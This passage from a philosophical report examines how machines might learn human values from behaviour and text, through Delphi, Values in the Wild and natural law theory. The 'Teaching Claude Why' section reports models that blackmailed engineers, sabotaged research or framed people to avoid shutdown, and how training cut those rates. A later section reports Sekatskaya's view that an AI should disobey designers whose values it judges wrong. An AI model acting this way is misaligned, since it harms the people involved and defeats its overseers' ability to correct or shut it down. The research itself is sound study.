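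The missing assumption is therefore a claim about when people's choices follow what they value. Requiring b to be positive is a crude version, because it implies that people follow their values more often than they go against them. More specific claims are better, and some are easy to accept. Drivers who know a city probably choose their routes fairly well, which may be why the method works with map data, but hardly anyone would say the same about gamblers in a casino late at night. Counting choices can't establish these claims, for much the same reason that counting acorns doesn't show what is natural for an acorn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that models of human choice should include people's reasons for acting, which might help to show when a choice is good.

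For natural lawyers, "acting well" means more than following one's own values. The boy who enjoys frightening his younger brother may do so very reliably, with no sign of temptation or confusion. A machine could infer his rewards perfectly and learn only that he values dominating people. To learn from behaviour that knowledge is good and domination isn't, it would also need a claim about when people pursue what is really worth pursuing. *The Specification Trap* considers the reply that a designer may simply assume a normative framework and use data to fill in the details. We did this in the cake calculation, which gave a definite answer once we decided to trust the order made in advance. But we couldn't have learned from the lunches alone that we should trust that order, and a designer who wants to apply the method to friendship or revenge will have to get the corresponding claim from an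 account of what is good for people.

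## Learning values from what people write

The woman at the canteen counter chose cake at 70 per cent of her lunches, and her choices fitted several incompatible accounts of what she valued. Suppose she also writes to a friend, "Had the cake again, and was cross with myself all afternoon." That sentence makes it much more likely that she values salad more but is tempted by cake.

People express much in writing that their behaviour doesn't show. They give reasons for what they did, praise other people, regret their own choices and make general claims about what is good for people, as in health leaflets and funeral speeches. In novels and advice columns, they judge choices they have never had to make.

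Writing can also mislead. The woman may want to sound sympathetic to a friend who is on a diet, but she might write the same sentence if she had an eating disorder. Text therefore doesn't remove the underdetermination, though it usually leaves fewer possible explanations. People also write mostly about unusual things. Newspapers mention murder far more often than napping, so a machine that judged how common habits are by how often people mention them would get some of them badly wrong.

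### The reasons in a diary

Consider an invented diary entry:

> Early train to see Ruth. Took soup, as she isn't eating. She slept most of the afternoon and I did the crossword. Didn't tell her about my job, it would only worry her. Should have gone in March, when she asked.

A machine could learn three things from entries like this. One is what people do, such as taking soup to someone who is ill. Another is what they approve of, since the writer evidently thinks she ought to have gone sooner. The third is their final reasons, which are the ones they give without appealing to any further reason.

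The new natural law theorists look for final reasons by repeatedly asking why. If we do the same with the diary, the answers soon run out.

| What the writer did | The reason she gives | A further reason she may have had |
|---|---|---|
| Took soup | Ruth isn't eating | Ruth's health |
| Kept quiet about her job | It would worry Ruth | Ruth's peace of mind, or her own wish to avoid a difficult conversation |
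| Did the crossword | None | Play, or just passing the time |
| Went to see Ruth | None | Friendship, family duty, guilt |

The writer gives only two reasons, and neither is final. We can still ask why it matters that Ruth isn't eating. The answer is presumably that Ruth's health matters, but the writer doesn't mention health.

She thinks she should have gone in March because Ruth asked, and she doesn't suggest that Ruth needed soup then. So the visit probably had some point apart from the soup. The obvious one is friendship, but the entry would read the same if Ruth were a sister she has never liked, or someone who once lent her money.

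The writer did not need to name the final good because she knew why she was on the train, and few people explain in their diaries why it is good to have friends. A basic good needs no further reason, so people seldom need to state it. They write much more about means, because they have to work those out. Ordinary text may therefore be a poor record of the reasons natural lawyers most want to find. People do state final goods in eulogies and in letters to their children, but then they are also trying to console or impress somebody.

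A machine could sensibly guess from other people's writing that the diarist visited out of friendship, since many people who describe visiting the sick mention it. But if she went out of guilt, nothing in her entry would correct the guess.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model starts by learning to predict text. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the writer used more probable. After "Took soup, as she isn't", a well-trained model will give high probabilities to "well" and "eating". To predict this well across billions of passages, the model has to learn a great deal about why people do things and what they think of one another.

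The procedure is the same whether the writer is sincere, lying or inventing a murderer's thoughts. At this stage the model can continue a sermon or a ransom note, with no settled tendency toward either.

Developers then train it further to change which continuations it produces. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This moves the model toward whatever the raters approve of, regardless of their reasons. Other methods start from written principles. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a document it calls a constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Claude writes and revises training examples to fit it. Unlike raters, who can prefer an answer without knowing why, people who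 write principles have to put at least some reasons into words.

When a trained model answers a question about friendship, a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether it reflects how people usually treat their friends, what writers or raters approve of, or the reasons people give.

### Averages and ideals

Bear and Knobe argued in 2017 that people's idea of what is normal combines what they take to be average with what they take to be ideal. In a later experiment with three colleagues, they asked people about 40 everyday quantities. People thought that the average person watches 3.38 hours of television a day and that the ideal amount is 1.63 hours. When asked for a sample amount, they gave 2.87 hours on average, between the two. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average people had estimated for 29 of the 40 quantities. Cups of coffee and swearing were among the exceptions.

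Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, looked for the same effect in 15 language models. For each of 500 concepts from ten areas of life, they asked separately for the average, the ideal and a sample. The sample from OpenAI's GPT-4 fell on the ideal side of its own average in 304 of 444 cases, where chance would give about 222.

The researchers couldn't know exactly what GPT-4 had read about television, so they also invented a hobby called "glubbing". They gave the model a list of 100 people's glubbing hours, with an average of 45 and a grade from A+ to D− beside each number, and asked it to pick a sample. The samples averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better grades and 36.5 when fewer hours did. They showed no significant shift when the grades favoured the middle, were random or were absent. GPT-4 also reported the list's average correctly throughout,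 so it had not simply miscalculated.

*A Theory of LLM Sampling* treats the shift as a general rule of how models choose, but part of it has a rival explanation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a sampling fault to the training that makes models follow instructions, after which a model can describe a spread of answers correctly and still fail to draw from it. Such a model's samples could miss the average for reasons unrelated to ideals. This might account for some of the 304 cases, but it explains the glubbing results much less well, because there changing only the grades shifted the samples.

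The experiment measures a mixture of habit and approval, not goods. Glubbing is good for nobody, and the experimenters assigned the grades without giving a reason. The model's samples still followed the approval.

GPT-4's ideals also differ from people's. Of the 40 quantities in the human study, GPT-4 gave zero as the ideal for 19, while people did so for one. People put the ideal share of high-school students who drink under age at 13.71 per cent, and GPT-4 put it at zero. Perhaps people were being realistic, while GPT-4's answer reflects published writing about teenage drinking, most of which warns against it. When Sivaprasad and colleagues compared how far samples moved toward the ideal, they found practically no correlation between the model and people (−0.02).

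The match was better for typical examples of a kind. Bear and Knobe had written short descriptions, such as a high-school teacher who knows her material but bores her class, and people rated how average, ideal and typical each one was. For 39 of 46 descriptions, GPT-4's typicality ratings were shifted from its averageness ratings toward the ideal, and here the correlation with people was 0.33.

Neither people nor models treat the typical teacher as the average one. A traditional Thomist may welcome this, because "natural" doesn't mean "frequent" on that view either. But a widely shared picture of a good teacher is still an opinion about teachers, and it could be wrong, as people were once wrong about what a healthy diet is.

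### Delphi and the ratings of crowds

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built a system called Delphi to learn directly what people approve of. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), they trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. The judgments came from paid online workers, most of them white, educated Americans. They published a fuller account as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar plan in 1951, to collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them.

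On cases it had not seen, Delphi's answers matched the workers' judgments 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. It also handled small changes of wording well, judging that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. A version trained on only a thousandth of the examples reached 86.9 per cent, presumably because the underlying model had already learned much of what people approve of from ordinary text before it was trained on the ratings.

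Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a certain group has a certain human right, for example that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi disagreed with 1.3 per cent of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed the wording to say that the group *should* have the right, disagreement fell to 0.2 per cent. They suggest that Delphi had picked up the difference between how the world is and how people think it ought to be. That seems right, and it means that some of Delphi's disagreements may have accurately described how people treat the homeless.

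Delphi did poorly on questions about other cultures. It labeled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive. It also gave wrong answers to questions that no worker would think to write, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. Members of the public soon found more of these errors, and Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* collects some of them. In one series of questions, Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but not $15 billion. The website carried a disclaimer within days of the launch.

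To repair such errors, the researchers collected new ratings on the topics where Delphi had failed, which cut disagreement on the human rights statements to 0.7 per cent. They also built a hybrid that combined Delphi's predictions with ten rules from a philosopher's theory of common morality, including one against killing. These rules supplied a standard from outside the crowd's ratings, which had led to an obviously wrong answer.

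Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made a more basic criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that an average of people's judgments cannot replace a system of ethics, because people work out their ethics by arguing and by dissenting from the majority view. They also point out that the training data mix several kinds of judgment. Delphi's answer to "Drinking soy milk if I'm allergic to soy" was "It's bad", which is medical advice. Its answer about Mormons who drink coffee was religious, and its answer about people who clean a toilet with a national flag was political. Some of its other answers, such as "It's expected" for mowing the lawn with a mower, seem to report only a habit.

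Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts moral judgments but doesn't prescribe them. Talat and colleagues reply that a moral judgment is a prescription no matter who or what produces it. They have a point about the wording. Delphi answered "It's wrong", which a visitor to the website would naturally take as a verdict. An answer such as "Most of our raters would call this wrong" would have been a prediction.

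Delphi, then, measures approval, with some habit mixed in. Ratings of actions can't show which goods the actions serve, even if every rater judges well. Delphi's answer to "helping a friend" was "It's good" and its answer to "helping a friend spread fake news" was "It's bad", although a person may do either for the sake of friendship. Likewise, a crowd would rightly give a low rating to the bookkeeper who stole to pay for her son's operation, although she acted for the good of life.

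Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models and found that the tests mainly check whether a model matches human judgments of carefully chosen scenarios. This is a limitation because a model can do well on such tests without giving any reasons for its judgments.

### Counting values in conversations

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied the values that models and users express outside tests. They took 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 whose answers needed judgment rather than facts alone. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and gave each value a short label. Human reviewers who checked the method found that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8 per cent of the time.

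The researchers counted anything as a value of Claude's if it was a consideration of what is good or right, rather than of fact, that seemed to guide an answer, whether the answer stated it or only implied it. This gave 3,307 different values. For users they counted only values that people stated outright, and found 2,483. Claude's commonest value was helpfulness, which appeared in 23.4 per cent of the conversations. Six values were among the ten commonest on both sides, and the table shows how often each appeared:

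| Value | Share of conversations, Claude | Share of conversations, users |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Efficiency | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Clarity | 16.6% | 2.2% |
| Professionalism | 22.9% | 1.5% |
| Thoroughness | 14.3% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 5.3% | 1.4% |

The two columns can't be compared directly because their counting rules differ. Users stated no value in 54.9 per cent of the conversations, which fits the suggestion from the diary that people seldom spell out their reasons.

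Hardly anything in the table is a basic good. If we asked a user why she wanted a clear report, she would mention her manager or her readers, and we could then ask why that mattered. "Authenticity" may be an exception, because the 1987 list of basic goods includes harmony among a person's judgments, choices and behaviour, though someone who asks for an authentic cover letter may only want one that doesn't sound machine-written.

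This doesn't show that people care more about clarity than about friendship, because they were asking an assistant for help with tasks and so talked about what makes a task go well. They sometimes gave final reasons too. Huang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a reunion to strengthen the family's bonds, which they would label "family bonds". But they counted that label the same way as "efficiency", and then grouped Claude's labels by similarity of meaning. To find the basic goods, they would have needed to record which values people wanted for the sake of which other values.

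The study measures Claude's habits, meaning the considerations its answers usually express, and these depend a good deal on the situation. "Healthy boundaries" came up disproportionately when people asked about relationships, and "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events. Claude often repeated a value the user had just expressed, such as "authenticity", and strongly resisted users' values in only 3.0 per cent of conversations. Its answers would therefore be poor independent evidence about what is good for people. For users, the study measures stated approval, and most of the things they approved of were means to other ends.

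### Asking people for their reasons

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them and why, instead of waiting for them to mention it. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose a way to do this in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms. The diarist may prefer the early train, have the goal of getting Ruth to eat, and follow a norm of visiting the sick. We could know all this without knowing what she finds worth attending to when she is with Ruth.

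The procedure gathers such answers and records each one on a "values card", together with the kind of situation it applies to. People then compare two cards for the same situation and say whether one is wiser. Suppose a friend is ill and hasn't asked for help. One card might describe respecting her privacy, and another noticing what she needs before she has to ask. If people judge the second wiser, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second. They call the resulting network a moral graph and propose that developers align AI systems to it. They argue that a system that only carried out its operator's intentions would also help to wage wars or make addictive products.

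This method comes closer than the others described here to recording final reasons. With it, the diarist could have been asked the question her entry left open. The comparisons also let people say that they have learned something, as the diarist had by the time she wished she had gone in March.

But an arrow in a moral graph leads from one value to another that participants judge wiser, whereas asking "why?" leads from a means to its end. Someone can think that noticing a friend's needs is wiser than respecting her privacy without thinking that respecting her privacy is a means to noticing her needs. The value with the most arrows pointing to it therefore needn't be a basic good. It is the one participants most approve of as a way of handling that situation, so the graph measures approval too, though of reasons rather than actions. A natural lawyer could use the same interviews to look for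 basic goods by asking "why?" until participants had no further reasons to give.

### Training a model on reasons

If text contains reasons as well as verdicts, developers can train a model on either. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compares the two approaches, mostly using the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The main test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22 per cent of cases.

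The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new answers to similar situations, using instructions that led the assistant to discuss its values as well as behave well, and removed the instructions before training. Training on these answers reduced the rate to about 3 per cent, and nearly three times as much text of this kind reduced it to about 1 per cent.

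Other training examples didn't resemble the test: a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a careful answer in keeping with the constitution. Three million tokens of this advice (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like examples improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate audits.

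This is good evidence that training on explanations can change conduct in situations the explanations never mention, but weaker evidence that the reasons themselves made the difference. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 per cent, so talking through dilemmas alone achieved very little. The rewritten answers probably explained more, but they also gave better advice. Similarly, the instructions used to produce the improved test-like examples prompted the assistant to reflect, but also told it to be open and to defer to people. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

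They also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI characters behave admirably. A large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The researchers suspect that the original fault came partly from science fiction, since Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the model learned from novelists what AI characters tend to do and did the same, though the novelists were presumably describing this behaviour without recommending it.

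The reasons in these examples are mostly moral. After training on advice, the model rejected blackmail because it would be manipulative, violate someone's privacy and put the model's own survival above integrity. A natural law theorist would ask why privacy and integrity matter, and the examples don't appear to have been designed to answer that question. The experiment measures the model's conduct, which is a kind of habit, and shows that training on reasons that stop well short of the basic goods can improve it.

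Kutasov and colleagues tested a limited set of failures, and they acknowledge that their audits can't yet rule out situations in which a model would choose to do something catastrophic. They have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale, and they think the methods could become less effective as models become more capable, though they haven't seen this happen. It seems that explanations carry over further than examples of good behaviour alone, and that nobody yet knows how far.

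In a smaller finding, Kutasov's team reported that models trained on the documents answered questions about values differently when asked "What does Claude think?" than when asked "What do you think?" The gap remained after the team added high-quality examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it appeared even in the later Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn to describe a character's values more faithfully than it expresses them as its own.

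## Which account fits a machine that learns values from data

Behaviour and text can give a machine many facts about people, including what they do, what they praise and what reasons they give. To advise or serve anyone well, it also needs a way to get from these facts to what is good for people. Both schools of natural lawyers explain how human beings do this. Thomists have begun to write about artificial intelligence, and a few people who work on alignment have turned to Aquinas, but hardly anyone seems to have applied the dispute between Grisez and his critics to machine learning. One could argue that derivation suits such a machine, that the new theory suits it better, or that the choice matters little. All three arguments are reconstructions from what the schools say about human knowledge.

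### Imitation and anchors

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish mimetic alignment, in which a machine imitates people, from anchored alignment, in which a designer connects its behaviour to values chosen on other grounds. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest apart from familiar exceptions such as lying to a madman with a gun. The anchors are intrinsic values, such as health, which are very close to basic goods.

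Kim and colleagues give Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example of imitation going wrong. Tay learned to converse from people on Twitter, and when some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied with similar ones. Imitation worked better for Johnson and Kuipers, whose robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians who did so. Kim and colleagues remark that it could have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had learned from the jostling crowds of New York. In a second paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) add that designers who select well-behaved pedestrians have already applied their own ethical principles. They think this is reasonable, provided the designers state and defend those principles and don't claim to have learned them from the pedestrians.

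A designer might try to avoid this by assuming that machines ought to have our values. The designer could then argue validly from facts about people to a directive. Kim and colleagues reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and because people don't want the values they observe in others. The second reason is less decisive than they suggest, since a man who despises his neighbours' values may be happy for a machine to copy his own. But he would have to explain why it should learn from him. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the same difficulty when it asks whether the data should leave out people who are plainly unethical or unreasonable, and who the moral expert would be.

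Kim and colleagues' main anchor is a test of the form of a person's reasons. Suppose a man steals a watch from an open display because he would like one and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches and he couldn't get away with it, so his reasons fail when generalised. Facts about people matter when a machine applies this test. For example, whether a driver may push into moving traffic depends partly on whether local drivers expect it and make room. A machine could use a survey to learn whether they do, without treating popular opinion as an authority on ethics.

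This is a sensible way to combine principles with data, but a test of consistency doesn't show what is worth having. A world where everyone made friends only for business contacts would be unattractive but consistent. Kim and colleagues also have a principle of maximising utility, which requires something valuable in itself, such as happiness. So their scheme needs something like a list of basic goods, and they don't explain how a designer would draw one up.

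Kim and colleagues criticise Anderson and Anderson for training a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists. They object that experts disagree, that irrelevant details can sway their intuitions, and that nobody can check whether the experts are reliable without already knowing the right principles. The new natural law theorists deny that they rely on bare intuition, but the objection about checking applies to any machine that relies on other people's judgment about what the basic goods are.

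### The goods as theoretical conclusions

The argument that derivation suits a machine is short:

1. A machine that learns from data can reach conclusions about what is the case.
2. If the goods follow from human nature, "friendship is good for human beings" is a conclusion about what is the case.
3. So such a machine can learn that friendship is good for human beings, even if nothing is good for the machine.

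This argument avoids the most criticized step in the human version, which goes from what completes a person to what that person should pursue. A machine doesn't need that step because its developers can instruct it to help people get what is good for them. A vet treating a lizard is in a similar position. On Aquinas's account, the machine could hardly take the step for itself anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for him, the precepts of natural law bind every being that shares human nature, and a machine doesn't share it.

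The second premise is harder to apply than it looks, because someone has to interpret the data in terms of proper development to find out what completes a human being. A machine with full records of a billion lives could calculate how often people lie, quarrel and fall ill. Those frequencies wouldn't show which of these are failures, because a statement about how a species lives, such as "the wolf hunts in packs", doesn't report a frequency.

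A defender can reply that human writing is full of such judgments, so the machine needn't work them out from counts. Handbooks for parents say that babies begin to smile at about six weeks, and that a doctor should see one who hasn't smiled by three months. Teachers write that a pupil has lost interest in everything, and mean that something is wrong. A model that has learned from such writing can presumably apply the idea of proper development to new cases about as well as the writers could.

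But the writers are sometimes mistaken. In 1873 Edward Clarke, a Boston physician, warned that hard study damaged young women's reproductive health. An 1885 survey of women graduates found no sign that college had harmed them. A machine could have corrected Clarke from the figures, but only because he and his critics both took health as the standard. If he had written that scholarship was unwomanly, a survey of illnesses could not have refuted him. So the reply works when writers share a standard and disagree about the facts, but a machine that relies on their judgments has no obvious way to choose between them when they disagree about the standard.

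Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, avoid the idea of proper development by starting from survival. They argue that human groups can't last without five things: short-term survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. In their view, anyone who valued the opposite of one of these would be valuing human extinction, which would leave nobody to value anything. They also find all five in a passage of Aquinas, presumably question 94, article 2, and think he was right about the core of human nature even if he is out of date on much else.

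The proposal has practical merits. Anthropologists and historians can test whether groups need these things, and nobody has to accept a theory of essences first. It also makes the instruction that a model should be "helpful" more specific, since Hou and Green can say that helping means promoting the five values.

The argument from extinction is weaker than it looks, though. Someone who wanted humanity to die out for the sake of other animals would hold a terrible view but wouldn't contradict himself. He would value an outcome in which nobody values anything, just as a person can want to be asleep. Hou and Green are right that nobody can value anything unless people survive, but this doesn't show that people ought to value survival.

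Hou and Green also treat truth differently from Aquinas. They include it in their list because people need beliefs that are "true enough" to stay alive and teach their children. Aquinas puts staying alive on the first of his three levels and knowing the truth on the third, and he doesn't present the third as a means to the first. So he gives more support to their list than to their reason for including truth. Friendship isn't on the list. The closest item is society, which people need because somebody has to raise them, nurse them and supply them with goods. But a colony whose members cooperated efficiently and cared nothing for one another might last just as long. Hou and Green say that the five values, construed more generously, are also the foundation of flourishing, but facts about survival don't show how generously to construe them.

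A traditional Thomist could use a broader standard. Biology, psychology and history together suggest that people do well when they are healthy, attached to others, able to learn, occupied with meaningful work and free to direct their own lives. On this view people often prefer things that aren't good for them, so a machine should try to find out what is good for them rather than simply satisfy their preferences.

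This gives friendship a much better place, but the sciences don't settle how to describe it. Eating nourishes people and also brings them together, and a biologist needn't call either one the real purpose of meals. Friendship likewise protects health, spreads information and consoles people, and it may also be worth having for its own sake. Even if the machine found the right description, knowing what is good for people wouldn't make it pursue their good. Its developers would still have to give it that aim and check its conclusions against at least a provisional list of goods.

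### Tracing reasons

A new natural law theorist could argue that a machine can find the basic goods in text without a description of human nature, because text contains people's reasons. The machine could trace these reasons from means to ends, and the reasons at which people stop would be the basic goods.

People often leave their final reasons unstated, as the diary showed, but a machine could interview them or compare many accounts of the same kind of action. The claim that these reasons end at the basic goods is the bigger problem. The machine would learn only that people treat certain reasons as final, and the lists of basic goods that natural lawyers publish don't always match.

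Murphy's nine basic goods include excellence in agency, but the reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks how often reasonable people do anything for its sake. Murphy leaves out pleasure and the absence of pain, although people take aspirin because their heads ache. The reviewer also imagines a man who steps into a coffee shop just to enjoy the smell. A reason-tracing machine would record the smell of coffee as the end of a chain of reasons, and it might find nobody who mentioned excellence in agency. Murphy could say that this mistakes what moves people for what gives them a reason, but the machine's method could not detect that mistake.

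On the new theory, people tell the two apart by insight, which draws partly on their own inclinations as they experience them. So a machine apparently needs inclinations of its own. Training arguably gives a language model one, a tendency to produce answers that people approve of. But if a child learns the good of knowledge through curiosity, a model with this tendency would at best learn the good of approval.

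Thomists use the term "connatural knowledge" for knowledge that depends on what the knower is like. Mooney and Nowacki's *Aquinas on Connaturality and Education* explains it as the kind of knowledge that beings of a certain nature readily acquire. Dogs, for example, know scents that people mostly miss, although people have noses too. In ethics, connatural knowledge is knowledge by inclination, and it tracks interests that people have because they are human.

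Aquinas doesn't say that inclination is the only source of moral knowledge. Haldane (2024), in *Aquinas and Anscombe on Connaturality and Moral Knowledge*, traces the idea of knowledge through inclination to passages in which Aquinas distinguishes it from scientific knowledge of religious and moral truths. In Aquinas's best-known example, someone who has studied ethics can judge rightly about chastity by reasoning, while a chaste person judges rightly because the virtue has become second nature. The example seems to leave room for a machine that judges rightly without the inclination, but it doesn't show that somebody with no human inclinations at all could do so, because the student of ethics is human and has presumably felt some attraction to other people.

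### Learning the goods from testimony

A machine without insight could rely on people who have it, as a customs officer who can't smell the drugs in a suitcase relies on a dog that can. If those people grasp that friendship is good, and the machine reports what they say accurately, its users can benefit from what those people know.

Pakaluk (2026), in *Contradictions in Natural and in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI does not understand and only "predicts the speech of those who do". He also denies that it can be a witness in the sense Socrates meant when he told Polus that he wanted him as the one witness to his argument. Such a witness holds a view with conviction, is ashamed to find that he has contradicted himself about something important, and may even change his life as a result. Pakaluk thinks a model has no life to change, and he found that he could prompt one to affirm a contradiction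 whenever a discussion required it.

He may be right that a model can't be this sort of witness, but people learn from many things that aren't. We can learn from a court interpreter who doesn't believe the testimony she translates, or from a printed table of boiling points, which can't believe anything. We need only that the original source understood the subject and that nothing distorted the report on the way. Pakaluk's argument is stronger when applied to the first condition. A model that predicts what people say will predict both those who understand friendship and those who don't, and it needs some way to tell them apart.

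The customs officer can check the dog by opening the suitcase, but there is no check that simple for what people say about friendship. One can ask whether they act on what they say, whether they still believe it at the end of their lives, and whether people with wide experience agree. These checks are useful, but each assumes something about who is likely to understand friendship.

For most advice, testimony is probably enough. A doctor who has never had a migraine can treat one well, and a machine that has learned from others that friendship matters for its own sake can tell a lonely man that his evenings with friends aren't wasted time. The machine has more trouble when people with insight disagree. If only half of them call pleasure a basic good, the machine can report the disagreement or apply a theory, but it can't re-examine the good itself.

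A machine that knows the goods may also not know what to do about them. Suppose the lonely man is offered a better job in a city where he knows nobody. Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Full Moral Virtue?*, argue that a machine can't have practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis, because such wisdom is neither following rules nor generalising from cases. If they are right, the machine could know that friendship and skilled work are both good and still lack the practical wisdom a wise friend would bring to the decision. Its advice wouldn't necessarily be worse, because it might often reach the same recommendation in another way. The man can also judge its advice for himself, but he can't check what an agent does for him while he is asleep. Testimony therefore seems a safer basis for a system that advises people than for one that acts alone.

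### If both schools describe one fact

Murphy holds that the same fact makes it true that friendship is to be pursued and that it is an aspect of human flourishing. If he is right, a designer might conclude that it doesn't matter which of these two truths a machine learns.

That conclusion is too quick, because a machine could learn from psychologists that friendship is an aspect of flourishing and never use this when somebody asks what to do on Saturday, much as the woman in Murphy's comparison never connected her neighbour with the novelist. Developers can connect what the machine knows about flourishing to the advice it gives by telling it to treat every aspect of human flourishing as something for people to pursue. That instruction is sound if Murphy is right, but if he is wrong, the developers have built in a mistake that the machine's data may never expose.

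Murphy's thesis is more useful as a reason to check the two methods against each other. Derivation is likely to go wrong when its theory of human nature is bad, and reason-tracing when the reasons people give are insincere or confused, so each may catch errors that the other misses. They would catch fewer if both learned from the same text, because the psychologists and diarists who wrote it may share a prejudice. The choice of method could therefore matter a good deal to which mistakes a machine makes, even if it matters little to what is true.

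Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, suggests a more ambitious kind of agreement. If moral realism is true, meaning that moral truths hold independently of anyone's opinion, an AI might discover the same truths that people do. She compares this to mathematics, where a proof is correct whether a person or a machine finds it. She calls this agreement natural alignment and thinks there is "a decent chance" of it under realism. She doesn't claim more because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

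Sekatskaya's mathematical comparison helps least on the question of proof, where she needs it most. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a proof, whereas natural lawyers disagree about whether the first principles of ethics can have one. Her realism also concerns values that don't depend on the details of human or artificial nature, while Finnis and Lisska agree that human goods would be different if human beings were. On either natural law account, an AI, like anyone else, could discover that friendship is good for human beings, but this wouldn't make friendship good for the AI or give the AI an obvious reason to care. Sekatskaya accepts that even an agent who recognises an obligation may not act on it.

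She adds that an AI that found its designers' list of values to be wrong would have a duty to disobey them. The designers would then need to use their own understanding of what is good to judge whether the AI had made a discovery or an error.

Her other route to natural alignment doesn't require realism. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes because they swim in the same water, and agents who have to cooperate may similarly arrive at the same norms, such as a rule against killing members of their own group. This is plausible for rules that keep a group going, but like Hou and Green's argument, it supports cooperation much better than it supports caring about a friend who has nothing left to offer.

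### Ninety essays against ten

Suppose a machine learns about friendship from 100 essays. In 90 of them, the writers value friendship only because friends lend money, recommend people for jobs and help during an illness. The other ten writers say a friend is worth having even when he can do nothing for you. The case and its analysis are original to this report.

A machine that learns values from frequency would conclude that friendship is merely useful and note that a tenth of writers disagree. On that basis, it may advise a man that he can drop an old friend who has lost his money and his health. Adding essays from other countries and centuries might change the proportion, but the new figure would have no more authority than the old one. If 95 per cent of all writers had called friendship merely useful, the machine would return to its first answer. Only a value from outside the count, which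 Kim and colleagues would call an anchor, could correct it.

The derivation does not depend on the views of the 90 per cent, just as it does not depend on how many people in an iodine-poor valley have swollen glands. The argument is that friendship completes human beings because they are social and rational. A machine looking for evidence would probably turn to studies of loneliness, which could easily mislead it. Suppose they show that people without friends fall ill more often. This is a good reason to have friends, but it is the kind of reason the 90 writers gave. To conclude that friendship is good in itself, the machine must judge that a life with friends is more complete, whatever the effects of having them. If it takes its judgments about complete lives from the same 100 essays, it will reproduce the majority's view. It would need other evidence, such as how small children attach themselves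 to playmates who are of no use to them, and a good theory of what that evidence means.

A reason-tracing machine traces the reasons each writer gives for valuing friendship. For 90 writers in a hundred, those reasons lead to money, work and health, and for the other ten they end at friendship itself. If the machine records only where the reasons end, it finds that friendship is a final reason for ten people in a hundred, which is hardly better than counting. But it can also examine what the 90 do when a friend is of no use to them. Suppose 60 of them describe, in other passages, sitting with a dying friend or grieving for one who never did them any favours. Their conduct then fits poorly with their theory that friendship matters because it is useful, much as the historian's reading every evening fits poorly with the view that knowledge is only a tool.

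Pointing this out is a dialectical defense of friendship, similar to what Socrates did with the people he questioned. Pakaluk doubts that a machine could make such a defense properly, because Socrates was trying to bring others to something he already saw with conviction. Still, a machine could put the two passages side by side and let the writer see the point for himself. That couldn't settle the matter by itself, since a writer may decide that he was right about friendship and foolish to sit by the bed. Somebody's insight into which of the two to give up would correct the reason-tracing machine.

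If the machine treated the essays as testimony and weighed them, it could become almost certain that friendship is merely useful. This example assumes that the machine starts with even odds, and that each writer judges independently and has a 60 per cent chance of being right about whether friendship is merely useful or good in itself. Each essay then multiplies the odds in favour of its view by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The ten essays that call friendship good in itself cancel ten of the 90 that call it merely useful. The remaining 80 raise the odds that it is merely useful to 1.5 to the power of 80, or more than 100 trillion to one.

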